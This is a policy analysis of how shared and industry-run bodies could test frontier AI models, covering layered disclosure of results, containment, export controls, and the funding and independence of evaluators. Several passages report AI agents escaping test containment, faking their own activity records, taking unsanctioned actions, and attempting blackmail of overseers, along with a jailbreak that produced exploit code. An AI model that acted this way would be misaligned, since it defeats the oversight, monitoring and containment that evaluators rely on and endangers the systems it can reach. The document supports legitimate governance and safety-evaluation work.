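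### Who sees what

Ten members can share a test without all seeing the same things. Take the mock company network again. The model enters the forbidden payroll server in 20 of 50 runs, and in two of them it uses a previously unknown flaw in common server software. The body could pass on the evidence in four layers:

| Layer | Contents | Who sees it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw transcripts | Every command and all the reasoning in the 50 runs | The test team and two checkers from other members, on the developer's premises | During the test |
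| Graded results | One line per run: the task, whether the model crossed the limit, and how sure the grader was | The technical institutes of all ten members | Within 5 days |
| Summary | The 20 failures, the general kind of attack, what to repair, and what the developer held back | Ministries and incident response teams in all member states | Within 10 days |
| Public statement | The model's name and version, the dates, the access requested and received, and the number of runs and failures | Everybody | On a date announced before the test |

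Existing practice mostly has two layers, one for the developer and one for the public. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood weren't allowed to say on their own authority what OpenAI had removed. A shared body could add the two middle layers. A bank supervisor in Oslo, for example, needs more than the public statement to decide what to repair, but doesn't need the commands the model typed.

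The checkers matter because transcripts can be incomplete or falsified. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing, and found that the agents' methods of faking their own records affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Someone from outside the home state should therefore be able to compare the transcripts with the developer's server logs.

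The developer should see some transcripts, so that it can fix the model and dispute unfair grading. If it saw all of them, it could train the next model to pass. The test team could hand over ten runs chosen at random and never use those tasks again. For this to work, the developer would have to switch off its own logs during the test, which the European Commission can already require.

The maker of the server software should be the first to learn of the unknown flaw. Several members will have intelligence agencies that would like to use it, and telling ten governments before it is repaired would probably mean losing control of the information. The other members would get the details after the repair, or immediately if someone is already exploiting the flaw.

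Most arguments will be about what to remove. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information developers regard as essential trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a risk. One solution is to keep a disputed detail in the layer above instead of deleting it. For example, if the developer objects to naming the kind of attack in the summary, the technical institutes still get that detail but the ministries don't. The developer or its home state could veto such details, provided that neither could change the number of failures and the checkers could say publicly whether the missing detail affects the conclusion.

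### What the body owes in return

Developers can reasonably expect a body with this much access to keep their secrets and contain its own tests. The usual ways to protect secrets are vetting, company devices, a ban on taking copies away, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators under strict rules like these might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

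Containing models during tests is harder. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its own tests, so the problem isn't limited to companies under time pressure. The developers' failures that summer often had mundane causes, like Anthropic's configuration error. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a service that fetches software packages, and monitoring of the agents' reasoning wasn't running on those tests.

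OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company has changed since then, and a shared body should do at least as much:

- **Isolation.** The tests run in restricted environments inside virtual machines, and the whole cluster is cut off from the internet.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI concluded from the attack that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, so it now monitors all internal use of models that can operate tools.
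- **Attacks on its own defences.** Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or contact agents that they should be isolated from.

A body without its own frontier model would need a developer's help with the last of these. It would then depend on a company it tests, so it should borrow models from more than one developer.

Even small failure rates matter when there are many runs. Testing a model for 20 dangers, with 50 runs for each, takes 1,000 runs. If containment has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. A second barrier with the same failure rate would bring this down to 0.1%, but only if the two barriers fail independently, and a single wrong network setting could disable both.

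Sealed computing doesn't solve this problem, because encryption doesn't stop an agent from using a network connection. It can even make an escape harder to notice, because it hides what the agent is doing. The sealed machine therefore also needs to be cut off from the internet and to have a monitor inside that can end the run without revealing the test.

When tests run on a developer's premises, the agreement should name one person on each side who can stop a run at once without asking the other. If something gets out, the body should warn the owner of the affected system first and all members within a day. No member, including the state that hosts the body's servers, should be able to veto that warning.

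## When the developer is a private firm

Rules about who may stop a test, or who must be told about an escape, only help if they bind the developer, but treaties bind states. If ten states agreed that their shared body may test every frontier model, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no legal duty to that body until a national law, a licence or a contract created one. Both companies signed the Paris Declaration, but it is a political text that no court would enforce.

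### Three ways to bind a company

| | National law | Licence condition | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who enforces it | A regulator and the courts, usually with fines | The agency that grants the licence | The other party, usually by suing for money |
| How long it takes | Years | Days or months, if the licensing power already exists | Weeks or months |
| What happens if the company withdraws | It has to leave the market to escape the duty | It loses whatever the licence allowed | Access ends after the notice period |

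The EU chose the first route. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A treaty would probably take longer, because each member has to pass its own law afterwards and can add conditions, such as the American warrants for inspecting chemical plants.

Licensing is faster where a government can already refuse a licence. Norway has no frontier developer, but it has cheap hydropower, so it could make outside testing a condition of a data centre's licence. A developer that disliked the condition could rent computers elsewhere.

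An international body can sign a contract directly with a company without any new law. But courts are reluctant to make a company keep working with someone, so the contract should settle whether evaluators may finish a test they have started and publish what they have found.

Deep-sea mining is a precedent for combining these routes. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters under a UN convention, signs exploration contracts with private companies. Each company also needs a member state to sponsor it, and that state must have laws that make the company comply. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, asked the United States for a mining permit instead, since that country has never joined the convention. American AI developers could avoid an evaluation body's rules in much the same way as long as the United States stayed outside the body.

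### What the American and British institutes have agreed

The American and British institutes rely on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It summarised them but did not publish the full text, so outsiders don't know how long testers get, which version of a model they see, or how either side can end an agreement. Britain published short memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but they aren't legally binding.

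Voluntary access has produced useful results. In April 2026 Britain's institute reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts this result but also quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who thinks an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Both points are fair, because voluntary access works well as long as nobody objects to a test.

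### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed a letter requiring a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model. The rule applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

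The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It later reported that weaker models, including one from a Chinese developer, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but the government hasn't published contrary evidence.

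**The legal basis.** The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, pointed out several ways in which the department went beyond its earlier practice:

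- It treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered only the weights.
- It treated use through an API as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally wasn't one. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.
- It used a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries to restrict every foreigner in the world.

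Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends private letters like this about exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The case was still pending when the controls ended, leaving it unclear whether a court would have upheld them.

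On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. About 100 organisations got the model back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department revoked the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after it took effect, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

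By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for the government's research. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation, so they weren't all concessions, but the government had more access after the dispute than before it.

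Britain's institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The order made no exception for foreign evaluators, and Anthropic described the partners that regained Mythos on 26 June as American organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the institute seems to have said whether British testers were still using the models when the order arrived.

A Norwegian working inside Anthropic for a shared body would have lost access that Friday afternoon, even with a company laptop and a signed agreement, because the exemption for Anthropic's own foreign employees wouldn't have covered a visitor. Putting evaluators on the developer's premises therefore doesn't stop the home state from cutting off their access. Sealed computing might offer some protection if foreigners received only test results, but a department that counts remote use as an export might object to that too.

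A home state that wanted to cooperate could fix this in advance. American export rules already make exceptions for items that the IAEA and the OPCW need for their inspections. An AI evaluation body could ask for a similar exception, written so that the government couldn't suspend it by sending a letter to one company.

### Foreign testers who had to wait

In September, a White House request held up Britain's testers, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior official explained that the developers are "American companies" and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according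 to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The reports describe a request, not a legal order, but the company had good reason to comply because it had lost its two newest products for 18 days in June. The institute did get to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. The American review of Astra may have already finished, or the policy may have had exceptions.

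The White House dropped the request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers could talk to technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Most countries can't rely on a royal summit to regain access for their testers.

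The EU has waited longer. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and three months after the model's release, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The September request came even though the Commission had warned Washington after the June directive that security was a shared problem and that measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

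Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more of this because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thinks any British strategy that depends on the institute beyond the next two years is "unserious". The reversal in October is only weak evidence against his view, because the White House could make the same request before the next release.

### Executive Order 14409

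On 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing new models. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. National-security agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are above a classified threshold.
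3. Developers that take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them.
4. Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids, then get the models early so that they can prepare their defences.

The Federation objects that the same director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It wants research centres that work for the government, such as one run by the non-profit MITRE, to act as outside assessors. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

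Taking part is voluntary, but the directive has shown developers what the government can do to a model it distrusts. On 26 June another developer limited a launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. In October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

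The order leaves an international body very little to do. Foreign evaluators can't see the tests or the threshold, and they may never learn that a model exceeded it. They could still test for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. But if a shared body had to wait for the 30-day review and then needed 20 working days of its own, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests, the two tests would take about 58 days, more than two-thirds of the 84 days between the releases of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Testing at the same time would save four weeks, but the home state would have to let foreigners see a model it hadn't finished reviewing. There are no criteria for trusted partners, so the American government could allow this by naming the shared body as one.

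### OpenAI's plan for a mandatory test

OpenAI published a plan for compulsory evaluations on the day Trump signed the order. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the American institute, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The institute could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block a release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the institute missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

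The plan separates evaluating a model from deciding whether it can be released. By default, a model can be released once the legal deadline passes, even if its evaluation is unfinished. The deadline is well justified because without it a government could block every release by underfunding its testers. But it also allows a government that wants fewer tests to cut the same budget and let the deadlines pass. If the institute can run two evaluations at a time, each takes the full period the law allows, and five developers submit models in the same week, three of the models will be released without a finished test.

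OpenAI doesn't specify when the deadline would start. If it starts when the developer gives notice, a developer can use up the time by being slow to provide log-ins. It would be better to start counting once the evaluators have all the access they asked for, and to publish a notice whenever a model is released before its evaluation is complete.

A shared body would get more from this plan than from the executive order. The governments of Norway and Barbados could read the published findings, and developers could give models to trusted outside evaluators before or during the official test. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to use frontier systems only if they have gone through a "recognized safety evaluation". If American law counted a shared body's test as such an evaluation, developers would have a commercial reason to let it test their models. But foreign evaluators would still have no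 right of access, and the plan wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter. OpenAI talks of cooperation among "democratic nations", which leaves no obvious place for China.

### Trade secrets and who pays for a leak

A trade secret is valuable only while it stays secret. If someone at a shared body leaks a developer's training method, a court can punish that person, but competitors who have read it will still know it. Developers will therefore ask who would pay for the loss, which depends on who employs the evaluator.

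An American official who wrongly reveals a company's secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The US government may also have to compensate the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide companies had given to regulators, the Supreme Court held that revealing or using such data could amount to taking the company's property if the government had promised to keep it confidential. But the company had no such claim for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose it. A shared body should therefore publish its disclosure rules before it asks companies for information.

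Suing an international organisation is harder. States usually give these organisations immunity so that no single country's courts can control them. In 2016 an American appeals court dismissed a claim against the UN by victims of a cholera epidemic that peacekeepers had brought to Haiti. But the immunity isn't always complete. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that under the general American statute such organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The fishermen and farmers who brought that case later lost because most of the conduct they complained about took place outside the United States.

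A non-profit such as METR has no immunity, but it couldn't pay for a leak that cost a developer billions. Developers can therefore reasonably object to both kinds of evaluator.

States could keep the body's immunity and still compensate developers for leaks. The body could accept binding arbitration in its contracts with developers, and its members could pay into a fund to cover any awards. If a serious leak has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $500 million, the expected cost is $10 million a year, or $1 million for each of ten members. But the fund would need the whole $500 million if a leak happened in the first year, so members would need reinsurance or an agreement to pay more.

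A developer may worry more about a member government passing its secrets to a local competitor than about thieves. American developers might reasonably have this worry about the governments of France (home to Mistral AI), Canada (Cohere) and Japan (Sakana AI), but they have little reason to have it about Barbados, which has no competing developer.

What the rival could learn matters more than which country it is in. A report that a model entered a forbidden server in 20 of 50 runs helps a competitor's salespeople, but only the training data and code would help the competitor build a better model. Ministries don't need the data or code to decide whether to use the model, so the body can keep them on the developer's premises. It could also give each government a copy of the report with slightly different wording, so that leaked text can be traced to its source, though this wouldn't help if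 an official described the contents in conversation.

Developers can also use fear of rivals as an excuse to withhold information. If a developer shares a secret with cloud companies that compete with it but refuses to show it to a government institute, its objection probably isn't about competition. The body could ask developers to list the outsiders who already have the information they want to withhold.

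### Whether the developer has the strongest veto

Before a closed model is released, its developer can stop a test by withholding access, or simply by not replying to a request. Some people therefore argue that votes and treaties matter little, and at this stage they are mostly right. After release, the developer has less control because anyone can test the product as a customer, but it can still close accounts and withhold the version without safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't veto later tests of that model.

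The events of 2026 suggest that the home state's veto is stronger. In June Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign users and couldn't. In September it withheld a model from an institute it had worked with for years, and British testers got access to the latest models again only after the White House changed its mind. The home state can also pass a law that requires a reluctant developer to give evaluators access.

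When a developer refuses a test, outsiders often can't tell whether the firm or its government made the decision. Anthropic didn't explain why it had left the British institute out, and for a while British officials suspected American pressure but couldn't confirm it. This matters because a foreign government needs to put pressure on whoever is responsible. A shared body could ask any developer that refuses a test to declare whether a government had asked it to refuse. Some developers would be under orders not to say, but even a refusal to answer would give the members a clue.

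### Making refusal expensive

Foreign governments can't take a closed model by force, but they can make it costly to withhold by closing their markets, refusing to buy, or working through insurers.

The best evidence about market access as leverage over developers comes from Italy. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Four weeks later it restored the service with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made these changes even though Italy hosted no frontier developer and had only a small share of its customers. But adding an age check is a much smaller concession than showing foreigners an unreleased model, and the order rested on a law that applied across the EU, so other countries could have followed. In January 2025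 the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

The June directive is weaker evidence of foreign governments' leverage. Anthropic offered the American government a lot within 18 days, but that government had shut the company out of every market at once, which only a home state can do. The EU can fine a developer as well as exclude it from its market. A country the size of Barbados would need to act with many others.

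**Procurement.** Cloud companies that want to sell to American federal agencies go through a security assessment called FedRAMP. No law makes them sell to the government, but hundreds of products have passed. The companies accept outside assessors because the customer is large and the rules are the same for everyone. Thirty governments could have a similar effect by agreeing to buy only tested models, especially if the agreement also covered hospitals, schools and state-owned banks, and they wouldn't need permission from the developer's home state.

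Procurement gives even a very large buyer limited leverage over a developer. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, as Just Security notes, but the company still launched its most capable models four months later. Developers also know that a ministry will find it hard to stop using a model its staff depend on. The testing clause is therefore most useful in the first contract, before the ministry has moved its work to the model.

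Insurance can be an effective way to get private firms to accept inspection without involving the police, as shipping shows. The insurers that cover most of the world's large ships against liability normally require an approved inspection society to certify each vessel. An owner who refuses inspection loses the insurance, and many ports won't admit an uninsured ship.

AI insurance is much less developed. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard policies, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to cover lawsuits because insurers wouldn't offer enough coverage. A company worth close to $1 trillion, as Anthropic was by September 2026, can also pay for many accidents itself.

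A private developer's customers often can't go without insurance. If insurers charged a hospital or a small bank more for using an untested model, those customers would push the developer to accept a test. Insurers don't yet have enough claims to know which test results predict losses. Governments could help them learn this sooner by requiring banks to insure themselves against damage caused by AI agents, and by giving insurers the shared body's findings.

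## Evaluation bodies set up or paid for by developers

Developers can also set up an evaluation body themselves, without waiting for insurers or governments to push them. They already have the models and can sign a contract with each other in weeks. But every member would be a company the body tests, and a member that dislikes a rule can leave or refuse to agree to it.

The oldest group of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes advice on methods, such as how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and it and charitable donors set up a fund of over $10 million for outside research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. It doesn't test or certify its members'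 models, and it can't punish a company that breaks a promise. Of the seven powers in an evaluation, it has only a share in setting the test, on which it gives advice.

### Two rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other API access with some filters switched off. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. The companies published their results together in August.

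Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. But o3 behaved at least as well as Claude Opus 4 in most of the tests. In contrived scenarios, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the people in charge of them. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. It also found that the Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks.

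Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in which a competitor did better on some points, which suggests that the tests were honest. But they had only the access a favoured customer might get, and either company could have ended it. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary API access over an alleged breach of its terms, although it said that access for safety tests would continue.

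Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each tester would learn what a competitor is about to launch. Like institutes that assess each other, the companies might be lenient with each other. If five developers each tested the other four, every round of releases would need 20 tests.

### The White House accord

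On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists four layers of checks that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
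3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports.

The accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories named no auditors. The outside auditor is supposed to examine the controls rather than test the model. In the earlier example of the mock company network, an auditor could confirm that an alarm rings when the model enters the payroll server without learning how often the model enters it.

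The signatories also did not specify what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality, and that an auditor might have helped to design the controls it is checking. Her firm sells audits of this kind and would probably gain business from strict rules on qualifications, though that doesn't make her wrong about the gap.

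The administration met the companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to check against. The White House's AI task force has until about 1 February to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (120 days from 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). None of the published dates concerns what the auditors will tell the public or foreign governments.

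### A regulator for AI on the brokers' model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it, and almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. An expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and can overturn the penalties.

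In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The industry would fund the body, so the testers wouldn't depend on Congress for money and could offer salaries that attract engineers. The body could also change its tests faster than Congress can change a law, and a government agency would back it by punishing developers that refused.

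The White House considered the idea but then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus first, which in effect gave opponents a veto. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for a standards body without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set qualifications for auditors, write rules for reporting incidents, and define what the developers' voluntary promises mean in practice, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The founders were still debating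 whether it should also test models. By early December they had not announced a launch.

SAFA would copy FINRA but have no counterpart to the SEC. A developer could leave SAFA and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA loses its business.

The FINRA model has weak points even with a government agency behind it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that no FINRA examination has produced a national-security secret. An AI test could easily produce one, such as a working method of attacking a power grid. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for spies. It becomes a branch of the intelligence services if it treats too much as secret, but the United States may learn about a capability from an adversary if the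 body avoids dangerous subjects.

Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance who receives which results. The public would get ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and the government would get classified details. They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to distrust an industry-funded American body, so they would reserve seats for allies.

These two remedies conflict, because an ally with a seat but no security clearance would see the rating and have to trust the Americans about the reasons for it. American rules normally let the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A private body therefore keeps more control over its findings if it designs its tests without government intelligence, though the tests may be worse. Nguyen and colleagues want a small cleared group to pass intelligence to the test designers,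 and it would be worth agreeing beforehand that this help doesn't give the government a right to classify the results.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watches people work and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. The operators' chief executives see each other's grades at a yearly meeting, but the public doesn't see them.

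Operators have strong reasons to take a bad grade seriously. The industry's mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and uses the grades in setting premiums. After a serious accident at any plant, federal law can make the owners of all other plants pay more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, has inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down.

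INPO has needed that regulator. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's two top executives left the following year after a harsh letter from INPO's president.

AI developers have less reason to inspect each other well than nuclear operators do. When nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most supplied their own regions, so a neighbour's bad grade didn't bring them customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same corporate customers. AI developers also don't share liability for accidents as nuclear plant owners do, although Congress could require it. If five developers had to split the cost of any serious accident equally, each would want to know which of them was the most careless.

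INPO's secrecy would also work badly for AI. Operators speak openly to inspectors because the report stays inside the industry, and people who live near a plant can rely on the public regulator instead. Barbados has no regulator inside OpenAI, so a confidential grade would be useless to it.

### Where a company can say no

A company can use the membership rules of a developer-run body to protect itself. Some people in the industry fear that the rules set by SAFA's founders would keep competitors out. SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models, and its threshold could be low enough to burden small companies with audit costs or high enough to exempt a dangerous model. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations.

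A company can also hold up a standard if all members have to agree, just as one state can hold up the chip rules that need every state's signature. Majority voting would prevent this, but an outvoted company would be more likely to leave.

The developer's contract with the evaluator usually covers both its veto over publication and the time allowed for testing. If evaluators have too little time to find anything, the developer doesn't need to suppress their report. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

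Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on better terms can lose the work to one that doesn't. SAFA could fix this by making every member sign the same contract with any qualified evaluator, with a minimum testing period and a publication deadline, but its founders would have to give up their bargaining advantage.

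### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, even for the sake of safety. In the United States, agreements to fix prices or limit output are normally illegal whatever the reason. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. For AI developers, the position is probably roughly this:

| What the developers do | Position in American law |
| --- | --- |
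| Tell each other about a flaw in safeguards and how to repair it | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, customers and launch plans |
| Adopt one test method and report format | Usually lawful if the process is fair and open |
| Agree to release nothing until an outside test is finished | Uncertain, because a court would weigh the gain in safety against the lost competition |
| Agree to release nothing before a certain date | Very risky, because it looks like an agreement to limit output |
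| Decide separately to delay | Lawful if there is no agreement behind it |
| Ask Congress together to require a delay | Lawful, even if the law would hurt competitors |

Good intentions don't exempt agreements between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1988 it ruled against a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic product. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. A common AI standard should therefore be a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

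Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in September 2026 so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because they could protect the leading companies from competition. His concern is reasonable, since those companies would write the standard. But current law also discourages useful contact between developers. Signatories of the Paris Declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, want developers to share information about serious incidents with each other, but a cautious lawyer might tell them to say as little as possible.

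In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests passing such information through a third party. An evaluation body could collect incident reports, remove launch dates and business plans, and send the rest to everyone. It could also test each model without telling competitors when the model is due. Governments are better placed than companies to bring about a pause, because a developer that waits for a test required by law needs no agreement with its rivals.

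### Who pays the evaluator

When a developer picks and pays its evaluator directly, the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer happy. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the case of the accountants Arthur Andersen, who earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud. They say research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards management, but the evidence is more mixed. A 2002 study by the accounting scholars DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned large consulting fees from struggling companies were no less likely to warn that those companies might fail.

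Other industries provide clearer evidence. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings, while its competitor Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in 2012 that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings, and that the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers.

The best evidence is an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that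 a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

Koivula and Tlaie's plan for AI resembles the Gujarat system. Each large developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, so a developer spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them between companies. The developers could still stop paying or refuse access. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want multi-year commitments that tie money and access together, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They also want the safety standards funded entirely from outside the industry. Public funding avoids the developers' influence, but the home state could cut it after a bad result,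 as with any shared body.

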